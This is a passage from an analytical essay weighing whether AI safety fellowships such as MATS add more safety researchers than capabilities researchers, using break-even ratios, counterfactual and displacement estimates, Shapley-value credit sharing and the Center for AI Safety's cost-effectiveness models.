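Kidd thinks the true value of h ÷ g is far below eight. In 2023 he wrote that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. In the 2026 comment he raised this to about 100, though he wrote that ten "isn't crazy". The newer range puts h ÷ g between 0.01 and 0.1, so MATS would pass the test even if he had understated the harm 80-fold.

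Kidd argued in 2023 that safety had more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers worked on pointless things like image generation. The second claim does not fit the graduates who matter here. Two of the three alumni in the 2024 survey were working on pretraining at Anthropic, which is among the least pointless kinds of capabilities work. If a pretraining researcher at a leading lab speeds up dangerous AI 50 times as much as the typical researcher Kidd had in mind, his 2023 figures would put h ÷ g between five and ten, around the break-even point. His 2026 figures would put it between 0.5 and five, below that point.

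A factor of 50 may be too high, and MATS's safety graduates are not typical either, since many of them also work at leading labs. But the conclusion depends far more on this factor than on whether the ratio of graduates is 8 to 1 or 18 to 1. Kidd has not published the reasoning behind his new estimate, which is up to 20 times more generous than his previous one, even though the count of graduates in capabilities rose.

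Some people would deny that pretraining work at Anthropic does harm. If a strong Anthropic makes AI development safer, improving its models contributes to safety, and the two alumni may well have taken their jobs for that reason. Karnofsky, who now works at an AI company, argues that too many developers do not believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because that would help them to win and to recruit. On this view, h could be negative for Anthropic and positive for a less careful competitor. None of the published counts is broken down by company.

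### Adding people to both sides

Another defence of MATS in the discussion of Bergal's post relies on the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers, so it doesn't require an estimate of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, or 10 to 1. If MATS adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to 7 to 1. Apparently, a programme could send half its graduates into capabilities work and still improve the situation.

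Whether the argument holds depends on what making AI safe requires. Suppose building dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years, so 10,000 capabilities researchers would build it in ten years, while 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. With 500 more people on each side, dangerous AI arrives after about nine and a half years, by which time the safety researchers have done about 14,300 researcher-years of work, or 43% more. The argument therefore holds if the world mainly needs a certain amount of safety research before dangerous AI arrives.

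The argument that extra safety researchers make up for extra capabilities researchers fails if the world mainly needs time. Having more interpretability researchers does not help parliaments pass laws or governments negotiate treaties faster, and the additional 500 capabilities researchers would leave them nearly six months less to do so. Someone who hopes for an international ban on the most powerful systems and doubts that technical research will succeed would see the extra safety researchers as poor compensation.

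The ratio is also a very lenient test. If people working on capabilities outnumber those working on safety by 10 to 1, a programme that sent nine people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety would still improve the ratio. Kidd's lower figure of ten may come from this reasoning, since it matches the supposed imbalance between the two fields, but an imbalance alone doesn't show how much good or harm one more person does.

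MATS's actual record looks much better than the invented one. If 500 graduates split 8 to 1, about 444 go into safety and 56 into capabilities. In the same model, safety researchers get 44% more done and dangerous AI arrives about three weeks sooner. The model leaves out computing power, which also limits how fast AI improves, so three weeks may be an overestimate. It also counts all capabilities researchers equally. If each of the 56 did the work of ten average researchers, dangerous AI would arrive more than six months sooner, while the gain in safety research would still be 37%.

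### Safety research that makes products better

The calculations so far leave out any effect that people in safety jobs have on capabilities. Kidd doubts that safety and capabilities work can be separated. On The Cognitive Revolution, he compared AI to a plane, with capabilities researchers working on the engine and safety researchers on the steering. He said that training from human feedback was meant as steering, but once people saw that the plane would land where they wanted, they got on board and then wanted a faster engine. The only way he could imagine to avoid this was for a secret lab with enormous resources and a completely loyal staff to release nothing until the end.

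Kidd is undecided whether that research did more harm than good. He thinks it helped set off the boom that began with ChatGPT, but that somebody else would soon have developed the method. He also doubts that another year or two without ChatGPT would have helped safety much, because so few people worked on it. The boom brought people into the field, and better models made new kinds of safety research possible, such as experiments on debate. A critic could answer that the field might have grown in those two years, and that governments would have had the extra time too. Kidd acknowledges that the field might have grown, but thinks the training efforts of the time were achieving little.

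In the discussion of Bergal's post, one participant raised a more radical objection, suggesting that some of the people whom MATS counts as safety researchers belong on the capabilities side of the ratio. Some alignment methods work on today's models but may fail on systems much more intelligent than people. These methods make current products reliable enough to sell, and the revenue pays for more powerful models. The participant did not fully believe the most extreme version of this argument, which would treat a great deal of useful work as harmful. For example, a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files helps to sell the agent, but researchers also learn how to monitor agents by building it.

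Even a small side effect of this kind can matter more than the graduates who openly work on capabilities. Suppose each safety researcher speeds up AI by a fraction k of what a capabilities researcher does. At 8 to 1, the break-even value of h ÷ g becomes

8 ÷ (1 + 8k)

| Acceleration by each safety researcher, as a share of a capabilities researcher's | Break-even value of h ÷ g |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
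| 10% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0.9 |

If each safety researcher speeds up AI by more than 12.5% as much as the capabilities researcher does, the eight safety researchers together speed it up more than the one capabilities researcher. Critics who focus on the few alumni in pretraining may therefore be looking at the smaller part of the problem, if there is a problem. The programme would pass even in the bottom row of the table on Kidd's 2026 figures.

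Under one rule that researchers have proposed, safety work is worth doing or publishing despite its side effects if it covers a larger fraction of the remaining path to safety than of the remaining path to powerful AI. A method that got 2% of the way to safety and 1% of the way to dangerous capabilities would qualify. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either fraction, and people who disagree about how hard alignment is will disagree about nearly every case. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too purist about side effects, but accepts that there are arguments on both sides.

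The side effects also depend on where people work. Kidd says that interpretability researchers can do excellent work on freely available models that are somewhat behind the leading ones. For other research, such as testing whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, he thinks the field will need more capable models. A fellow who studies interpretability at a nonprofit can therefore avoid much of the problem, but has less influence over what the labs do.

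### What working at a lab does to people

A person's job title at the time of a survey does not show what they will work on later. In the discussion of Bergal's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed judging talent programmes by whether they mostly send people where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By this standard, a fellowship that places its best graduates on Anthropic's safety team has a problem even if none of them ever works on pretraining, because they hold shares in the company, their friends work there, and their next promotion may be to a team that builds the models.

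That is a plausible account of how people change, and a lab fellowship that is no longer limited to safety, like Anthropic's, makes that change easier. But nobody seems to have measured how often staff move from safety to capabilities teams within the same company, or the reverse. MATS's long-run career data might show this for its alumni, if it records teams as well as employers.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice on working at the leading AI companies. It first published this advice in June 2023, and the later version puts much more emphasis on the harm such a job could do. It now distinguishes roles that aim to reduce catastrophic risks from roles that mainly speed up AI, tells readers to judge each company's record, warns that the working environment could change their views, and suggests government bodies and nonprofits as alternatives. It still thinks a job at one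 of the companies can do a great deal of good. One reader complained that the charity had changed its tone substantially without acknowledging it. Many people now at the labs chose their jobs under the older, more encouraging advice.

Bergal accepts that talent programmes can do harm by misleading the public about key ideas, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions as a substantial negative. But she argues that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that a few more graduates can hardly speed up capabilities work, whatever effect the movement had in its early days. She expects most programmes to add far more to work on catastrophic risks than to capabilities.

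The argument is strong for an ordinary engineer who joins a team of hundreds, but weaker for someone with a rare skill or a new idea, such as the founders of Mechanize. It also applies to safety researchers, because the labs' safety teams have grown too and the next hire may matter less than an early one did. Bergal, who works for the programmes' main funder, thinks that many people whom Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers are about to hire would do more good by starting or leading talent programmes.

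Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of taking such a job. He joined Anthropic in November 2025, although he thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future. He thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

He believes that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, because a leading lab can do things that outsiders can't, such as study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and set an example for the industry. He also feels worse about the present situation when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison may mislead, since it leaves out what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

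The other part does not depend on Anthropic being good. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to add to whatever it does. But a particular job can do enough good to outweigh this, and Carlsmith thinks the work of people like Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez on Anthropic's safety teams does. He considers his own work on Claude's character a similar case, although it may also make Claude a more attractive product.

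This argument defends safety staff much better than it defends the alumni in pretraining. Pretraining researchers contribute most directly to what the company does, so their work is good only if Anthropic is. Someone who accepts both of Carlsmith's arguments would therefore not count Anthropic's pretraining staff as a harm. Someone who accepts only the second would count them against MATS but still count the safety staff in its favour.

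Carlsmith takes the concern about incentives seriously. He has kept the right to write freely about AI, apart from work on his own projects, and plans to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He concedes that he is adding to an already heavy concentration of safety researchers at one company. One reader thought his essay made a complete case against joining Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion, and wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith is candid about his incentives but still has them, so Williams's charge that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies applies to him too.

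### Whether they would have done capabilities work anyway

Critics who ask whether fellows would have reached safety teams without MATS should ask the same about fellows who went into pretraining. In 2023 Kidd said he believed that most fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless. He pointed out that the typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It advertised mostly through AI safety and effective altruist channels, required some knowledge of the subject, asked applicants to engage with hard questions about AI risk, and paid much less than a typical fellow could have earned as an industry intern.

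If he is right, MATS deserves little blame for most of its graduates in capabilities, and some of those now in safety would otherwise have been building AI. But "working in AI" includes many kinds of job. People in AI safety don't worry about a mathematician improving a bank's fraud detection. If a summer at MATS gives that mathematician the CV, contacts and reference to join a pretraining team instead, MATS has caused a move into frontier capabilities, even though the mathematician would have worked in machine learning anyway. Alumni most often credit MATS with better skills and a stronger CV, which are useful for both safety and capabilities jobs.

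Suppose 100 people finish a programme, and 80 go into safety, 10 into capabilities and 10 into something else.

| What the 100 would have done without the programme | Change in safety | Change in capabilities | Break-even value of h ÷ g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in safety or capabilities | +80 | +10 | 8 |
| 60 in safety, 5 in capabilities | +20 | +5 | 4 |
| 78 in safety, 5 in capabilities | +2 | +5 | 0.4 |
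| 60 in safety, 20 in capabilities | +20 | −10 | Good at any value |

The ratio among graduates is 8 to 1 in every row. In the third, the programme mostly trained people who were already going into safety, and its main effect was to help five others into capabilities. In the last, it drew people away from capabilities, which is a double benefit for anyone who thinks faster AI is dangerous. All four cases are worthwhile at Kidd's exchange rate, but someone who thinks a frontier capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good would reject the third.

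Supporters are inconsistent if they credit the programme for graduates who became safety researchers but tell critics that those who went into capabilities work would have done so anyway. Critics are tempted to do the opposite, saying that the safety staff would have come anyway while blaming the programme for every graduate who works on pretraining.

Displacement also reduces the effect of both kinds of hire. If Anthropic would have filled a pretraining job with an equally good engineer, the MATS graduate who took it added almost nothing to the speed of AI development. That seems likely for many such jobs, since the labs can recruit from the whole technology industry, whereas few people outside the programmes have experience of safety research. If displacement cancels 90% of the effect of each capabilities hire but only 70% of the effect of each safety hire, eight safety hires count as 2.4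 and one capabilities hire as 0.1, which raises the ratio from 8 to 1 to 24 to 1. If the labs instead hire every strong engineer they can find and have a fixed number of safety posts, displacement lowers the ratio.

The study of near-miss applicants would also help here if the evaluator recorded capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs and had a rule for mixed roles. If near-misses took capabilities jobs more often than fellows did, MATS would have been diverting people from that work. Moves into capabilities, like jobs on the labs' safety teams, are rare enough that MATS would probably have to pool its records with other fellowships.

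## Combining the estimates and dividing the credit

For an existing safety team of 100, the number of people that talent programmes added is

people added = 100 × a × b × c

where a is the share of the team who came through a programme, b is the share of those people who would not have come otherwise, and c is the share of that smaller group whose jobs the lab would not have filled as well with someone else. A sceptic might choose 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 0.4 of a person. A supporter might choose 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 21 people. None of these six numbers is outlandish, yet the answers differ by a factor of more than 50.

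### Which input matters most

| Input | Sceptic | Supporter | People added if the sceptic accepts the supporter's figure for this input only | Evidence for the three labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: came through a programme | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Incomplete lists of staff and alumni |
| b: would not have come otherwise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Participants' opinions, with no comparison group |
| c: job not filled as well | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Employers' impressions and a few headhunting cases |

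Nobody has published a measurement of any of the three inputs for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. With these ranges, b affects the result most, and measuring it would take something like the near-miss study. But the ranges are guesses too, and if a could be as low as 0.05, for example, it would matter more than b. Of the three inputs, a is also the easiest to measure.

The extreme answers, 0.4 and 21 people, each require all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges, so anyone who defends one has to defend all three choices. If each input were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the average result would be 5.4 people, with a standard deviation of 3.3, though these figures are calculated from guesses.

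Arb Research estimated that 5–10% of AI Safety Camp's participants became researchers because of the camp. This figure can't be used as b, because it is a share of everyone who took part, whereas b is a share of the people who reached the team. If 10% of a programme's participants enter the field because of it, and 40% enter the field in total, then b is 0.25 for the field as a whole.

The value of c must also describe the people counted in b, who may be weaker candidates than other hires and so easier for a lab to replace. Suppose 40 members of the team came through programmes and 20 of them would not have come otherwise. If labs would have struggled to replace a quarter of those 20, c is 0.25 and the programmes added five people. If labs would have struggled to replace half of all their hires, using that figure for c would wrongly give ten.

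### Adding years gained and subtracting capabilities work

The formula gives no credit for bringing forward the career of someone who would have joined anyway. To include that, the unit has to change from people to years of work:

years added = 100 × a × c × [b × L + (1 − b) × t]

Here L is how long a new person stays, and t is the average time gained by someone who would have come anyway. The formula assumes that displacement is the same for both groups. Suppose L is ten years and t is 0.3 years, or a little under four months:

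| | Years from people who would not have come | Years from earlier arrivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 4 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Supporter | 210 | 6.3 | 216.3 |

Acceleration accounts for 21% of the total on the sceptic's figures and 3% on the supporter's. If programmes brought people into the field a full year earlier, it would account for nearly half of the sceptic's total. Someone who doubts that the programmes change many careers should therefore care most about how much time they save. If b comes from a study too short to distinguish people who would never have joined from people who would have joined later, adding t would count some of the gain twice.

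Capabilities work needs its own values of b and c. Suppose the programmes send one graduate into capabilities work for every eight they send into safety, as MATS's latest ratio suggests. The sceptic's 20 safety staff then imply 2.5 graduates in capabilities work, and the supporter's 60 imply 7.5. If half of those graduates would not have done such work otherwise, and the labs could have filled 90% of the graduates' jobs equally well without them, the programmes added 0.125 of a capabilities researcher on the sceptic's estimate and 0.375 on the supporter's.

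The break-even ratio of harm to good is eight if we count graduates alone, but 3.2 on the sceptic's figures and 56 on the supporter's.

### When several programmes claim the same person

People rarely encounter only one programme. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told Bergal that she found 80,000 Hours before university and then joined Oxford's effective altruism group. Someone there told her to apply for the ERA fellowship, and she later did another at the Centre for the Governance of AI. All four organisations could count her as a success. Adding up the 2023 survey's shares for university groups, 80,000 Hours and conferences would likewise count some people more than once.

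Suppose a researcher needed a student group, a career adviser and a fellowship, and would have given up if any one of them had been missing. Each can truthfully claim full credit for the researcher, because the lab would not have gained that person without it. Together they would claim three researchers, although the lab gained only one. If the supporter is right that programmes added 21 people to the team, and each of the 21 needed the same three programmes, the claims total 63. If each needed five programmes, the claims total 105, which is more than the whole team.

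If the student group, the adviser and the fellowship would each have been enough to bring the person in, removing any one of them would have made no difference. Counting only the difference each one made therefore gives none of them any credit, even though the lab would have lost the researcher if all three had been missing.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the individual claims but rejects adding them together. The student group's claim compares the real world with one that has no student group, while the fellowship's compares it with one that has no fellowship. Because these are different imaginary worlds, the two results need not add up to the effect of removing both. To find the joint effect, we need a single comparison with a world that has neither.

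The values of b and c therefore depend on which programmes we imagine removing. For the whole movement, b is the share of former participants who would not have come if no programme had existed. For MATS alone, b is the share of MATS alumni who would not have come if every programme except MATS had existed.

Double counting can hide a waste of money. Suppose three programmes, all of them necessary, each spent $40,000 on the same researcher, whom a funder values at $100,000. Each programme can report a benefit of two and a half times its cost, but together they spent $120,000 to get $100,000 of value.

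In practice the claims may overlap less than this. An 80,000 Hours staff member once wrote that the charity rarely claimed more than 30% of the effect of a career change, and most often modelled its role as bringing the change forward by six months to four years. If other programmes claim similarly small shares, the total will seldom exceed 100%. But outsiders cannot tell whether 30% is right.

### The Shapley value

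Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who worked on game theory, found a way to divide a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it for dividing credit within effective altruism. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time. Each receives whatever the total rises by when it joins. Because that depends on who is already there, we repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, contributor i's share among n contributors is

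share of i = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where v is the value that a given group produces together and n! is the number of possible orders. With a student group and a fellowship there are two orders:

| | Student group joins first | Fellowship joins first | Shapley value of each | Counterfactual credit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | Group adds 0, fellowship adds 1 | Fellowship adds 0, group adds 1 | ½ | 1 |
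| Either is enough | Group adds 1, fellowship adds 0 | Fellowship adds 1, group adds 0 | ½ | 0 |

The shares add up to one person in both rows. With three programmes, each would get a third.

Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of joining a safety team with only the fellowship, a 20% chance with only the student group, a 90% chance with both and no chance with neither. The fellowship adds 60 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 65 points. The group adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25, and the two values add up to 90. Counterfactual credit would be 70 for the fellowship and 30 for the group, a total of 100, which is 10 points more than the two add together.

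The result depends on who counts as a contributor. If two programmes were both necessary, each gets half the credit, but counting the researcher and the lab, which were also necessary, cuts each programme's share to a quarter. In Sempere's example, three equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do apply for a job worth 100 units. The employer gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33. With only one applicant, the employer and the applicant get 50 each. By this method, when many people could do a safety job well, most of the credit goes to whoever created the post.

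Splitting one contributor into two also changes the shares. If a fellowship and a student group are both necessary, each gets half. If we count the fellowship's mentors separately, and they are necessary too, each of the three gets a third, so the fellowship and its mentors together get two-thirds. This matters for MATS because in its 2025 alumni survey only 13 people credited one-to-one support from MATS staff, fewer than credited a mentor's reference. Anyone who publishes Shapley values for talent programmes should therefore also list the contributors counted.

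Funders have also used simpler ways to share credit. When someone in the 2020 survey named coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy usually split the credit equally between the charity and the individual adviser. These shares add up to 100% and may be fair, but they are not Shapley values, because nobody had estimated what would have happened with only the charity or only the adviser.

### Choosing a rule for the decision at hand

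Counterfactual credit is a better guide than Shapley values for a funder deciding whether to support one more programme while the others carry on. Suppose an existing fellowship will bring three people into safety whatever happens. A funder could pay for a second fellowship that would recruit the same three, or for a course that would bring in one person whom nobody else would reach. The second fellowship has a Shapley value of 1.5 people, because it splits the credit for the three with the first, and the course has a value of one. A funder who maximised Shapley values would therefore choose the second fellowship, even though it would add nobody and the course would add one person.

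The Forum post makes a similar point about voting. Suppose one vote decides an election, and the better candidate's victory is worth $10 billion to the country. Dividing the benefit among ten million supporters gives each of them $1,000 of credit. But if any one of them had stayed at home, the country would have lost the full $10 billion, and that is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to vote.

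Counterfactual credit can mislead when several funders decide at once. In an example that Sempere borrows, two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund one project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth ten. Counterfactual credit lets each donor claim all 15 units from the joint project, so they may both choose it, producing 15 units in total instead of 20. The Shapley value would give each donor only 7.5 units for the joint project, so both would prefer the separate ones.

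The reply in the Forum post's discussion is that the donors should talk to each other. A donor who persuades the other to switch to separate projects adds five units, and a proper counterfactual calculation includes that. This is right in principle, though it requires each donor to predict how the other will respond. Coefficient Giving can avoid much of the problem because it pays for student groups, 80,000 Hours and MATS, so it can compare combinations of grants, such as all three against any two, without dividing the credit.

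Shared credit is most useful for reporting totals. If every programme published its Shapley value, calculated with the same list of contributors, a reader could add them up to get the movement's overall effect, which isn't possible with counterfactual claims.

The same rules apply to blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a harmful AI model that any one of them could have released alone. Each can say that the damage would have happened anyway, but under the Shapley value each is responsible for a tenth of it. Programmes could divide responsibility for graduates who go into capabilities work in the same way.

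### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models of programmes that try to bring people into AI safety research. They are the most detailed published calculations of this kind, and they show how much the results depend on judgement. The models did not cover MATS or 80,000 Hours, and did not estimate what share of a lab's staff any programme was responsible for.

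The unit was the quality-adjusted research year. This was a year of full-time work on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. A professor counted as ten such scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. A programme's benefit was the number of these years expected with it, minus the number expected without it.

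| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize contest on trojans (hidden flaws planted in a model) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
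| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a very strong scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. It cost only about $15 a head, and many of the guests were professors, each of whom counted as ten scientists. The Center for AI Safety assumed that attending would shift each guest's later research very slightly towards safety for many years, which adds up to a lot of research across hundreds of guests. But nobody had measured whether the guests' research changed, and if it did not, the event achieved nothing by this measure.

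Opinions about research topics mattered almost as much. The Center considered trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. When it modelled a similar contest with $15,000 less prize money, on a topic it considered 100 times as relevant, the result rose from 390 research years per $1 million to 9,900. Staff and survey respondents in the field supplied most of the assumptions, often after only a moment's thought. The Center had run the summer course itself, though it gave it one of the lowest scores.

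Another influential choice was to value research 20% less for each year of delay. The Center reasoned that new research fields tend to grow exponentially, so early work attracts more people. It considered even 30% plausible. At 20%, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models make better experiments possible, it is worth only 0.23 of a year done then. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of training a student who will finish a doctorate in eight years.

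The discount also makes acceleration more important. At 20% a year, a ten-year career is worth about 4.5 years of work done today, while time gained now keeps its full value. Acceleration would then account for 38% of the sceptic's total for the team of 100, up from 21%.

At the same discount, an average scientist's whole career is worth at most five research years, which allows a rough comparison with AI Safety Camp. In a fundraising appeal, the camp cited a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. At that cost, it would produce up to about 170 to 420 research years per $1 million, similar to the university group and the stipends. This assumes that its graduates become full-time scientists working on topics as relevant as adversarial robustness.

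The models fit the labs' safety teams poorly. The Center weights a professor as heavily as 100 engineers, but labs rely on engineers to run experiments and build safeguards. The calculation follows participants' careers and omits the other candidates for their jobs, so it doesn't account for displacement. The Center also warned that its models left out interactions between programmes. A student who joined the university group, received a stipend and later went to the social event could add to all three totals.
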